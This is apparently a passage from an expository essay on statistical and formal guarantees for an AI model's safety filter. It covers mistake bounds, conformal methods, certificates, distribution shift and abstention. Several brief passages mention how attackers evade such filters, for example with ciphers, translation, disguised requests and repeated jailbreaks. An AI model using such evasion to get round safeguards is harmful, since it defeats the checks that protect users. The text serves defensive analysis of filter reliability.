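For infinite classes, log N is useless, and a different measure replaces it. The measure is defined using a branching questionnaire, in which each request after the first depends on the verdicts so far and every path contains d requests. The class *shatters* the questionnaire if, for every path, some rule in the class gives exactly the verdicts on that path. The *Littlestone dimension*, named after the computer scientist Nick Littlestone, is the largest d for which the class shatters some such questionnaire.

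An adversary can force d mistakes by following a questionnaire of depth d and contradicting each prediction. A learner can also limit its mistakes to d. For the current request, it divides the surviving rules into those that answer 0 and those that answer 1. The two groups cannot both have dimension d, because the current request, followed by a shattered questionnaire of depth d for each group, would then form a shattered questionnaire of depth d + 1. The learner predicts the answer of the group with the larger dimension. If that prediction is wrong, only the other group survives, and its dimension is at most d − 1. Each further mistake lowers the dimension again, so after d mistakes all the surviving rules agree and the learner makes no more.

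The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every way. Such a set is a questionnaire with the same requests whatever the answers are, so the VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension, though it can be much smaller.

### A class that is easy in one sense and impossible in the other

Thresholds on a danger score between 0 and 1 have VC dimension 1, and 300 i.i.d. examples were enough to learn one. But their Littlestone dimension is infinite, so no learner has a finite mistake bound on arbitrary sequences.

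Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, describe an adversary that proves it. It opens by revealing that a score of 0 is harmless and a score of 1 is dangerous. From then on it tosses a fair coin for each verdict. The third request has a score of 1/2. If the coin makes it dangerous, the threshold must be at or below 1/2, and the next request has a score of 1/4. If the coin makes it harmless, the threshold must be above 1/2, and the next score is 3/4. The adversary always asks about the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold. With y = +1 for dangerous and y = −1 for harmless, the scores follow the formula

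> x_t = x_(t−1) − y_(t−1) / 2^(t−2), for t > 2.

Whatever the learner predicts, it is wrong with probability one half on each toss, so it makes T/2 mistakes on average in T tosses. (Block and colleagues state T/2 for the whole game. The two opening verdicts are not random, but the adversary can leave them out.) Some threshold still fits all the verdicts, because the interval halves each time and never vanishes. The best rule therefore makes no mistakes, and the expected regret is also T/2. Over 1,000 tosses, a learner can expect to make 500 mistakes, as many as if it had guessed, however much memory and computing power it has.

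This adversary's scores depend only on the coin, not on what the learner does, so it could write out the whole list of requests and verdicts in advance.

Suppose somebody shuffles that list of 1,000 before the learner sees it, and the learner sets its cut-off at the lowest dangerous score so far. It errs in round t only if the new request has the lowest score of all the dangerous requests in the first t rounds. After a shuffle, the chance of this is at most 1/t. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5, compared with 500 in the original order. The requests, the verdicts and the class of rules are the same in both cases, and the only difference is that the shuffled sequence is exchangeable.

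In the shuffled list, few new requests fall between the highest harmless score and the lowest dangerous score seen so far, whereas in the original order every request does. Rakhlin and colleagues find that the difficulty of such games depends on how the requests arise, regardless of how the verdicts arise. If the requests are i.i.d., a learner can keep its regret small for thresholds even when an adversary picks the verdicts.

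### Limited precision and limited computing time

The adversary needs ever more precise scores to keep hitting a shrinking interval. Haghtalab and colleagues use this to motivate weaker adversaries, whose choices are slightly blurred by random noise. A computer also limits precision, because it stores each score with a fixed number of digits. With 20 binary digits there are about 2²⁰ different thresholds, so halving makes at most 20 mistakes.

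More generally, a class of VC dimension d on inputs of n bits has at most about 2^(nd) rules, so a majority vote makes at most about nd mistakes. The infinite Littlestone dimension is therefore an idealisation that does not hold on real hardware. However, the finite bound can be of little practical use. Linear rules with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each form a class of up to 2^32,000 rules. A majority vote over this class would make at most 32,000 mistakes, but no computer could count the votes.

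Avrim Blum proved in 1990 that this obstacle is sometimes unavoidable if *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. Most cryptography also requires them to exist. He used one to construct a class of rules on n-bit strings. An efficient algorithm can learn the class from i.i.d. examples under every distribution, but no efficient algorithm has a mistake bound that grows only polynomially with n. Dana Angluin reports the result in a 1992 survey of computational learning theory.

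The construction resembles the threshold example. Roughly, Blum orders the strings so that a learner who has seen one string with its verdict can compute the verdicts on all later strings but not on earlier ones. With i.i.d. examples, the sample's earliest string in this order probably comes before nearly all the strings the learner will meet, so the learner can compute their verdicts. An adversary can present the strings from last to first, and an efficient learner then predicts each new verdict essentially no better than by guessing.

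Blum's title contrasts "distribution-free" learning with "mistake-bound" learning, so there too the term has its first sense.

### Prediction sets that adjust themselves

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced *adaptive conformal inference* in 2021. Its guarantee holds for every sequence and needs no class of rules, because it bounds only how often prediction sets miss the correct answer.

Ordinary conformal prediction computes its cut-off from a fixed error target α. The adaptive version replaces α with a working value α_t, which it updates after each case:

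> α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a target of α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged. A hit raises the working value by 0.0005, which makes the next set smaller or leaves it unchanged.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If α_t falls to 0 or below, the system outputs every possible answer. It cannot miss, so α_t rises again. If α_t reaches 1 or more, the system outputs nothing, misses, and α_t falls. The working value therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ for ever. Over T rounds the updates add up to

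> α_(T+1) − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses).

Since the left-hand side can never be large, the right-hand side cannot be either. Dividing by γT gives

> |misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

If α₁ is also 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 10,000 cases the miss rate must lie between 8.2 and 11.8 per cent, and after a million it must be within 0.02 percentage points of the target. The bound involves no probability, so it holds for every sample, however unlucky. After 1,000 cases it is loose, but summing the updates gives a tighter upper limit. Since α_(T+1) cannot fall below −γ, the system has missed at most 121 cases, or about 12 per cent.

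The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the model, so the prediction sets may be useless. Suppose the filter that sorts requests into ten categories has 99 fixed calibration scores, and the correct category of every new request scores higher than all 99. Ordinary conformal prediction then misses every time. The adaptive version misses the first 21 requests, which lowers α_t to 0.0055. When α_t is below 0.01, the cut-off rule with 99 scores makes the system output all ten categories. It does so for nine requests, until α_t is back at 0.01, and then misses the tenth. This cycle repeats as long as such requests keep coming. The long-run miss rate is exactly 10 per cent, as guaranteed, but the only sets that contain the correct category are those that list all ten.

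Misses can also cluster on the cases that matter. If 100 of 10,000 requests are about weapons, the system may miss all 100 and 900 of the others, and still meet its 10 per cent target exactly. A developer can run a separate α_t for the weapons category only if the system can identify which requests belong there. Even then, with only 100 cases, it could miss about 30 of them.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses failures that cluster in time. In its example, a hospital's contract allows no more than 5 per cent of the answers its chatbot releases to fail an automatic check of dosages and guidelines. A burst of failures in the first thousand answers breaches the contract, and a good record over the next hundred thousand cannot undo the breach. The proposed method tracks the evidence that each confidence cut-off is safe, and withholds answers until the evidence for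 at least one cut-off is strong enough. With high probability, the failure rate among released answers stays near the target at every moment, with a margin that shrinks as more answers are released.

To get this, Khosravi and Huo bring back some assumptions about how the data arise, so their bound no longer holds for every sequence. They assume that answers with worse confidence scores are at least as likely to fail as those with better scores, and that failure rates drift only within stated limits.

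Both methods require the truth about each case afterward, or at least about each released answer. In the hospital, a program supplies it immediately, but only for errors it can detect. For a filter that screens for dangerous requests, someone has to determine the correct category of each request, including those that looked harmless.

### Certificates for every nearby text

Online guarantees hold for every sequence, but they allow some mistakes. When even one failure of a certain kind is unacceptable, the developer can try to prove that a finished system does not fail that way on any input in a set S.

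Suppose the filter should still flag a known dangerous request after someone changes up to two of its letters. A text of 100 letters has about 3.1 million such variants, and the developer can run the filter on every one. If it flags them all, the developer has a *certificate* for this text against up to two changes. With up to ten changes there are more than 10²⁷ variants, too many to try, so the developer needs an argument about the filter itself. For instance, the developer may be able to prove from the filter's formula that changing one letter never moves the danger score by more than 0.04. A text that scores 0.9 then scores at least 0.5 after any ten changes, so if the cut-off is 0.5, the filter flags every variant.

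If the filter is right on every text in S, its error rate is zero under every distribution that stays inside S, no matter how often people send each variant. The traffic can change from one such distribution D to another, D′, which no first-sense guarantee allows. But an attacker can still translate the request into another language or describe the same weapon in different words, and the result will be far outside S.

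The certificate also depends on someone describing the right behaviour for the whole set. "How do I make a comb?" differs by one letter from "How do I make a bomb?", so a filter with a perfect certificate for the second question will always flag the first. The proof is correct, but it was wrong to assume that every nearby text is dangerous.

### Proofs about software

Programs can have certificates that cover far larger sets. Suppose a program copies a user's text into a block of memory with 100 places, numbered 0 to 99. Before each write, it checks that the next place's number is below 100 and stops if it isn't. Then no text, of any length, can make it write outside the block. We can prove this by reasoning about one step of the program at a time, without listing the texts. *Formal verification* extends such reasoning to whole programs and expresses it in a language that a computer can check.

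Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a recent example, in which the AI company and its partner Theorem had the language model Claude prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where testers feed data into the libraries. Each proof shows that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

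The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, in *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, mentions a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. There are more than 2^500,000,000 inputs of that size. The usual way to look for such bugs is *fuzzing*, in which a tool runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs, but it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A clean fuzzing run can support a statement about the inputs the fuzzer tends to generate. Fuzzing could easily miss this bug for years, while an attacker who knew of it could trigger it on the first attempt. Claude repaired bugs it found and proved the corrected code safe.

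Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because a separate program, Rocq, checked its proofs against the specifications. РБК-Україна puts the output at about 180 million lines of proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that language models suit this work well because a small checker, itself verified, rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again.

The proofs cover only single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They don't apply to a real machine that behaves differently from the model. The programmer kirancodes gives an example of such a limit from another project in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the verified program needs to run.

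A proof also covers only the properties in its specification. A decoder proven never to crash may still produce the wrong picture. A similar proof for the chatbot's filter would show that no request can crash it, but not whether it recognises a dangerous one. To prove that the filter flags every dangerous request, the developer would need an exact definition of "dangerous". If the developer could write that definition as a practical program, that program could serve as the filter.

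The table compares the assumptions behind each kind of guarantee.

| Guarantee | Rules considered | Feedback | Specification | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake bound | Some rule in the class must fit every verdict, and the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension | The correct verdict after each mistake | What counts as a correct verdict | Every sequence that some rule in the class fits |
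| Regret bound for Hedge | A finite comparison class, which need not contain a good rule | The correct verdict after each round | What counts as a mistake | Every sequence, if the adversary fixes each verdict before seeing the learner's random choice |
| Adaptive conformal inference | None | The correct answer after each case | What counts as the correct answer, and permission to output every answer or none | Every sequence |
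| Certificate for nearby texts | None, but the filter must stay fixed | None | The right verdict for every text in the set | Texts within the stated budget of a given text |
| Machine-checked software proof | None, but the program must stay fixed | None | The exact property to prove, and an accurate model of the machine | In Anthropic's example, inputs under 64 megabytes |

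## What can be guaranteed when test data may differ within stated limits?

Most guarantees a developer can use lie between the two senses. They allow the test cases to depart from the sample's distribution, but only up to a stated limit, called the *budget*. A larger budget covers more of what users might do but weakens the bound. Budgets also differ in whether anyone can check that real traffic stays within them.

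### No request more than B times as likely

The simplest budget limits how much more common any kind of request can become. Let D be the distribution of the developer's sample and D′ the distribution in use, and suppose that for every set A of requests

> D′(A) ≤ B · D(A).

Then

> err(h, D′) ≤ B · err(h, D).

The assumption applies to every set of requests, including the set on which the filter errs, so an error rate of 0.1 per cent can rise to at most 1 per cent when B is 10. No tighter bound is possible without further information, because D′ may put its extra probability on exactly the requests that the filter gets wrong.

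At B = 1,000 the bound is 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. In the cipher example, users raised the share of ciphered requests from 0.05 per cent to 20 per cent, so B was at least 400. Some requests, such as questions about a chemical discovered after the release, may have probability zero under D but not under D′. In that case no finite B exists, and the error rate under D gives no bound on the error rate under D′.

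The number of tests a developer needs grows in proportion to B. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a filter's error rate in use is at most 0.1 per cent, the developer needs about 3,000 tests without an error if the distribution stays the same, and about 30,000 if B is 10.

Sometimes B follows from the set-up. If students sent a tenth of the requests in the sample, and the filter later serves only students who behave as before, no request can become more than ten times as likely. In general, though, the developer can't determine B from logs. A kind of request might rise from one in a billion to one in a million, which makes B at least 1,000. Two logs of 10,000 requests would almost certainly contain no example of it. Requests this rare add little to the error rate, and a looser version of the bound allows for them. If requests that have become more than B times as likely make up a share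 η of the new traffic, the error rate is at most B · err(h, D) + η. To use this version, the developer has to know η.

Another budget limits the *total variation distance* between D and D′, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set. If the distance is v, the error rate rises by at most v. This budget allows entirely new requests, but a distance of 0.2 could raise the error rate from 0.1 per cent to 20.1 per cent.

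### Different requests, same correct answers

The bounds so far use the same correct rule f under D and D′. Statisticians call this situation *covariate shift*: the inputs have a new distribution, but the correct answer to each input stays the same (or, if answers are noisy, its probability does). If the developer also knows how the inputs have changed, an exact correction is possible. Give each test request the weight w(x) = D′(x)/D(x). Then

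> err(h, D′) = the average over random x from D of w(x) · [1 if h(x) ≠ f(x), otherwise 0].

Suppose the developer tests the filter on 9,000 requests in English and 1,000 in Spanish, and it errs on 9 of the English requests and 20 of the Spanish. The overall error rate is 0.29 per cent. In use, half the requests are in Spanish, while the mix of requests within each language stays the same. Each English request in the test then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each Spanish request gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The reweighted error rate is 1.05 per cent.

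Reweighting reduces precision, because a few tests carry much of the weight. Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 3,600, although the developer ran 10,000 tests. If only 10 of the tests had been in Spanish, each would have a weight of 500 and the effective sample size would be 40.

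*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) applies the same weights to calibration scores. The new request's real score is unknown, so the method assigns its weight to a placeholder score of infinity. The cut-off is the lowest score with at least 90 per cent of the total weight at or below it. If the 99 calibration requests have an average weight of 1 and the new request has a weight above 11, the infinite score holds more than 10 per cent of the total, so the cut-off is infinite and the system must output all ten categories.

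The method requires the weights to be correct and D′ to be fixed independently of the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) spells out the second condition. Attackers who study a released filter and then choose their requests break this condition, because the calibration data determined the filter's cut-off. An extension called *feedback covariate shift* lets D′ depend on the data, but it suits cases where the statistician, not the attacker, controls the dependence.

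The more serious difficulty is that a log of new requests shows whether the inputs have changed, but not whether their correct verdicts have. Suppose chemists discover that a common cleaning product can be turned into a poison in one easy step. Questions about the product should now count as dangerous, but people may keep asking them exactly as before. The developer could not detect the change from the log, so the reweighted error rate would be wrong without any warning, which is bad for safety. The developer could check whether the verdicts have changed by getting correct verdicts for a random sample of the new requests, but that sample would also measure the error rate in use directly, making reweighting unnecessary.

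Let λ be the smallest value of err(g, D) + err(g, D′) that any single rule g in the learner's class achieves, with each error rate measured against the verdicts that are correct in that period. If one rule fits both periods perfectly, λ is zero. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) proves that no learning algorithm with verdicts only from D can guarantee an error rate on D′ below a constant multiple of λ, even if it is allowed to refuse to answer when the inputs look different. Researchers have found better ways to test the inputs, which are described later in this section.

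Other assumptions about what stays the same are easier to test. Under *label shift*, the share of dangerous requests changes, but dangerous and harmless requests each look as they did before. Suppose the filter misses 2 per cent of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. If the dangerous share rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the overall error rate rises from about 0.1 to 0.29 per cent. Under this assumption the new log must be a mixture of two known kinds of traffic. A developer can check whether it looks like one, and a log full of requests written in a new cipher would fail that check.

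### Conformal prediction when the data drift

A developer who does not know how the traffic is changing can still trust recent cases more than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give calibration case i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, chosen before seeing the data, and give the new case a weight of 1. They prove that for independent cases

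> coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 · [w₁ · TV₁ + … + w_n · TV_n] / (1 + w₁ + … + w_n),

where TV_i is the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. The proof imagines picking one of the n + 1 cases at random, in proportion to the weights, and swapping it with the new one. If the data are exchangeable, a swap changes no probabilities and the coverage is the usual 1 − α. Otherwise each swap can cost as much coverage as it changes the joint distribution, which for independent cases is at most 2 · TV_i.

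Suppose 1,000 calibration requests arrived in order and the distribution moved by at most 0.0001 from each request to the next. With equal weights, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90 to 80 per cent. If each request instead gets 1 per cent less weight than the one after it, the guaranteed coverage falls only to 88 per cent. But the calibration weights then add up to 99 instead of 1,000, so the cut-off depends on fewer cases and the prediction sets tend to be wider. Setting all the weights to zero avoids any loss of coverage, but the system then outputs every possible answer.

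In data on Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90 per cent target over a long stretch, while the weighted method's coverage stayed near the target. The weighted method keeps its full guarantee if the data are exchangeable.

The same inequality holds when only the scores are swapped, which can give a much tighter bound. If users move from questions about football to questions about cricket, the text changes completely, but the model may answer both equally well. The scores then have the same distribution as before, and no coverage is lost.

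The inequality holds for every joint distribution of the cases, as a guarantee in the second sense would, but it contains distances that nobody knows. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes that the weighted sum is small, and that the result is meaningless if the sum is very large. If an attack replaces all the traffic overnight, every distance is 1 and the guaranteed coverage is below zero.

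Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, estimate the weights from data. They consider it infeasible to estimate D′(x)/D(x) from the raw text of prompts, because there are too many possible texts, so their method first turns each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning. A classifier then learns to distinguish the calibration prompts from a batch of prompts from the new domain, without needing correct answers for the new batch. A calibration prompt gets a high weight if the classifier assigns it a high probability of coming from the new domain. The new prompt's own weight can be very large, so the method replaces it with the largest calibration weight.

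They tested this on multiple-choice exam questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. The 16 models were open ones such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are weak by current standards. With a 90 per cent target, ordinary conformal prediction's coverage fell well short on some pairs for every model, and on more than half the pairs for several models. The new method raised the median coverage of every model and made shortfalls rarer, but its prediction sets were modestly larger.

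The guaranteed figure is still 90 per cent minus an unknown amount. That amount is small if prompts with similar meanings have similar scores, but an attacker will look for prompts where they don't, such as a dangerous request disguised as a cookery question. The method becomes cautious when the domains are very different. Lin and colleagues prove a formula which implies that, at a 90 per cent target, the system must output every answer if the effective sample size is below 9.

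### Small changes to a random request

Research on *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model, uses a budget for each individual input. The original request x is still a random draw from D. The adversary may then replace it with any text in a stated *perturbation set* U(x), such as all texts within two changed letters of x. The quantity to bound is the *robust error rate*:

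> Pr[some x′ in U(x) has h(x′) ≠ f(x)], where x is a random request from D.

For a fixed filter, the bound for clean tests applies in the same form to the robust error rate. Whether the filter misjudges some variant of x is a yes-or-no fact about x, so each original request is still one independent trial. If the filter judges 3,000 random requests and all their variants correctly, its robust error rate is at most 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With requests of 100 letters and two changes, checking every variant takes about 9.3 billion runs of the filter, unless a certificate covers all the variants of a request at once.

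Learning such a filter is harder than testing it. In *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser (2023) shows that a finite VC dimension is still enough for learning, but sometimes only if the learner may output a rule from outside the class. Some requests also conflict. For example, no filter can be robustly right about both the comb question and the bomb question, because each lies in the other's perturbation set.

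The guarantee depends as much on the random starting point as on the budget. A very rare request barely affects the robust error rate, even if every variant of it gets through, but an attacker who wants a nerve agent will start from such a request every time. Attackers may also go outside the perturbation set. A developer can compute whether two texts differ by at most two letters, but can't make attackers keep to that limit. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of people who post explicit images online and evade detectors with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle over the picture.

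### Adversaries that cannot aim precisely

In the threshold game, the adversary forced endless mistakes by asking about the exact midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold. A *smoothed* adversary cannot aim so precisely. In each round t it picks a distribution μ_t, and the next request is a random draw from μ_t. For every set A of requests, the distribution must satisfy

> μ_t(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ,

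where μ is a fixed base distribution and σ is a number between 0 and 1. This is the density-ratio budget again, with B = 1/σ, except that the adversary may pick a new distribution in every round after seeing everything that has happened. At σ = 1 the requests are i.i.d. draws from μ. As σ approaches 0, the adversary becomes unrestricted.

Let μ be uniform on danger scores from 0 to 1, and let σ be 0.1. The adversary must then spread each request's probability over scores with a total length of at least 0.1. Once the learner has narrowed the threshold to an interval of length 0.001, each request has at most a 1 per cent chance of falling inside it, and the learner makes no mistakes outside it.

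Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that this works for every class of finite VC dimension d. Apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a smaller term, the regret over T rounds is at most

> √(T · d · ln(T/(dσ))).

The proof treats the adversary's requests as a subset of a larger set of i.i.d. draws. Each round starts with k independent candidates from μ, and each candidate x is accepted with probability σ · μ_t(x)/μ(x), which the budget keeps at or below 1. The first accepted candidate has exactly the distribution μ_t, and the chance that all k are rejected is (1 − σ)^k. With σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, 185 candidates per round give a probability above 99 per cent that every round accepts at least one. The adversary's million requests are then a subset of 185 million i.i.d. draws. If very few of those draws land in a small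 region chosen in advance, very few of the adversary's requests can land there.

Over a million rounds with d = 1, lowering σ from 0.1 to 0.001 allows a tighter aim but raises the value of the learner's formula by only about 13 per cent. The same change would make the bound for a fixed filter 100 times as large. The learner does better because it sees the correct verdict after every round and can correct itself.

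It also has to know μ, and nobody can write down the base distribution of a chatbot's traffic. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) gives a method that needs neither μ nor σ. Its regret is about √(dT/σ), again up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do essentially better. For some classes with d = 1, an adversary with σ = 0.1 can force at least 250 mistakes on average in a million rounds, and one with σ = 0.001 can force about 2,630. This holds even when some rule in the class fits every verdict, so not knowing the distribution of normal traffic can lead to many mistakes when σ is small.

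These results concern yes-or-no verdicts. *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2024) constructs a class with infinitely many possible answers that is learnable from i.i.d. examples but not in the smoothed game. Learning fails even at σ = 1, where the inputs are i.i.d., because the adversary picks the correct answers after seeing all the inputs. With finitely many answers, a class that is learnable from i.i.d. examples is also learnable in the smoothed game, but learning may take many rounds. For example, there are about 2^4,700 texts of 1,000 letters, and with that many possible answers the paper's upper bound is useful only when the number of rounds is much larger than 4,700.

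Smoothness is plausible when inputs pass through something noisy, such as a sensor. It is much less plausible for text, since an attacker can paste the exact same jailbreak into a chatbot a thousand times.

### Permission to abstain

A guarantee for every D and every D′ is impossible if the filter must always answer. The proof used a sample containing only a question about bread, followed by a question about a pesticide. A filter that may reply "I don't know" escapes the proof by abstaining on the pesticide question. Goldwasser and colleagues build a theory on this idea, called *PQ learning* after their names for the two distributions. The learner gets n requests with verdicts from D and n requests without verdicts from D′. It must succeed for every D, every D′ and every correct rule f in its class, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ

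> Pr[the filter abstains on a request from D] + Pr[it answers a request from D′ and is wrong] ≤ ε.

The definition limits abstentions only on requests from D. If all the requests from D′ are of a new kind, the filter may have to abstain on every one. A filter that always abstains would still fail the definition, because it would also abstain on every request from D.

The option to abstain does not by itself guarantee a low error rate on D′. Suppose the rule for when the filter abstains is fixed before any requests from D′ are available. The filter must answer nearly all requests from D, and a few of its answers will usually be wrong. An attacker who finds a request that the filter answers wrongly can send it repeatedly, which makes the error rate on D′ 100 per cent. With unlabeled requests from D′, the learner can detect the repetition.

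The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary filter h that fits all the training verdicts. It then searches for another rule c in the class that also fits them all but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the new requests. If it finds one, the training data do not determine the right verdict where c and h disagree, so the filter abstains there from then on. Rejectron repeats the search on the requests the filter would still answer, and stops when no such rule remains.

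Suppose every harmless training request has a danger score below 0.6, every dangerous one scores at least 0.9, and h puts the cut-off at 0.9. If 30 per cent of the new requests score between 0.7 and 0.8, a cut-off of 0.7 fits the training data just as well but labels all of those requests dangerous, while h labels them harmless. Rejectron therefore abstains on scores from 0.7 up to 0.9. If only a few new requests scored in that range, it would still answer them, because it could make only a few mistakes there.

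The method works because the correct rule f is always one of the candidates for c. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new requests it still answers, f would fit the training data and disagree with h on all of those requests, so the search would have continued. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new requests, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never abstains on a training request and, by a VC argument, it also answers most other requests from D.

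With a million requests of each kind and a class of VC dimension 1, the theorem guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the filter errs on at most 2.2 per cent of requests from D′ and abstains on at most 1.1 per cent of those from D. Learning a threshold to within 1 per cent took only 300 examples when the distribution stayed the same. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that part of this difference is unavoidable. With a shift, the number of examples must grow like d/ε² in the worst case, while d/ε is enough without one, apart from logarithmic factors.

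One version of the theorem has no D′. Instead, an adversary who knows the training data, the filter h, the correct rule and the algorithm can replace any of the test requests with whatever it likes. With high probability, for every batch the adversary could produce, the filter's error rate is small and it abstains on few of the unaltered requests. This guarantee is close to the second sense of "distribution-free", although the training data must still be i.i.d. draws from D.

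The learner needs the whole batch before it decides where to abstain, which is awkward for a chatbot that must reply within seconds. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using the method afterwards, such as in a daily check of images a site has already published. They also warn against using it where it would abstain more often on some people than on others. If a face classifier has learned mostly from light-skinned faces, it is better to collect more varied data than to abstain on darker-skinned faces.

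The filter's abstention rate on D′ is at most its rate on D plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. A filter that abstains on 1.1 per cent of requests from D might therefore abstain on 51 per cent after half the traffic has changed, and someone has to decide what happens to those requests. The guarantee also still assumes that the correct rule stays the same, which nobody can test without new verdicts. If the best rule in the class can err on a fraction η of the cases under either distribution, no method can guarantee errors and abstentions below the order of √η. For η = 0.01 per cent, that is on the order of 1 per cent.

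### Refusing the whole batch

Rejectron must repeatedly find the best-fitting rule in a class, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes. *Testable learning with distribution shift* requires less of the learner, which gets the same data and either rejects the new distribution as a whole or accepts it and supplies a filter. With high probability, the learner must accept if D′ equals D, and any filter it supplies must have an error rate of at most ε on D′.

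This is a way to check a limit on how much D′ may differ from D. The learner only has to check the aspects of D′ that could cause rules in its class to make errors. It does not have to show that D′ equals D, which would take an enormous sample when requests have many features. The first algorithms compared the averages of simple polynomials in the features, such as products of two or three features, between the two sets of requests.

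Those tests were too strict, because they could reject D′ when its total variation distance from D was far smaller than ε. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that accept D′ at distances of about ε. It also gives the first PQ learners for linear rules whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features. These learners repeatedly find regions where nearly all the requests must be new arrivals, and abstain there.

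These algorithms place no limit on D′, but they assume that the training inputs have a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bits. Requests to a chatbot may not have such a distribution. The assumption is hard to avoid, because Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that without it the two tasks are computationally equivalent. They use the fact that a learner that rejects D′ as a whole must have detected some difference between the training and test requests. From this difference they build a weak test for single requests, which they use to split the requests into regions. In each region, either the learner accepts and supplies a filter, or the splitting continues until nearly all the requests in a region come from one of the two distributions. The combined filter abstains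 in regions where nearly all the requests come from D′.

Rejecting whole batches is therefore no easier than abstaining on single requests. For linear rules, both are at least as hard as learning formulas that join ANDs of features with ORs, a famous problem that was still open in May 2026. Klivans and colleagues also showed that a learner can avoid this difficulty for linear rules if, before seeing the new traffic, it can get correct verdicts on requests of its own choosing. A developer's expert reviewers could supply those verdicts, provided they can judge artificial requests.

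Neither abstaining nor testing removes the dependence on λ. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a bound for a PQ learner in which the probability of a wrong answer under D′ is at most

> λ_test + R · (λ_train + training error) + ε.

Here λ_train and λ_test are the errors under D and D′ of a rule that does well on both. The factor R multiplies the training error, as B did at the start, but the algorithm enforces R by abstaining, so the developer doesn't have to assume it. However, λ_test depends on the correct verdicts under D′, which the learner is not given.

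### Agents that can stop halfway

An agent that takes many steps can abstain by stopping. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study an agent that learns to imitate an expert in one environment and then acts in another, which may respond quite differently to its actions. The agent has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in the old environment, but only the situations from the new one. For example, a self-driving car might have dashcam footage from another city without the steering commands.

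Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one policy that fits the old recordings, along with a small set of others that also fit them, called *validators*. The agent follows the first policy until a validator disagrees with it, then stops. With a finite list of possible policies, the number of recordings needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length and with 1/ε². It does not grow with the number of steps if the total cost of a task has a fixed limit.

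A small set of validators is enough because of a rank argument like the one behind conformal prediction. If K validators and one rival policy are drawn independently from the same distribution, then by symmetry the chance that the rival disagrees with the agent before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). A further argument from game theory extends this result to the unknown expert, whichever policy the expert follows.

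The guarantee covers only the losses that occur before the agent stops. This suits a car that can pull over in a blizzard, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight.

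## Where and why do AI safety arguments pass from the first sense to the second?

Bounds with a stated budget, and filters that may abstain, can handle a change of distribution because their theorems explicitly account for it. It is easy to skip that step and apply a first-sense guarantee, which assumes the distribution stays the same, to whatever users do next.

### The argument in three steps

Suppose a developer has a PAC guarantee for the filter, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The faulty argument goes like this:

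1. The bound holds for every distribution: with 95 per cent confidence, the filter errs on at most 1 per cent of requests.
2. The requests that users send after release have some distribution.
3. So, with 95 per cent confidence, the filter errs on at most 1 per cent of the requests that users send after release.

This looks like an ordinary inference from "every" to "this one". To see what is wrong with it, we have to write step 1 out in full. Let h_S be the filter that the developer's method builds from a sample S. The theorem is:

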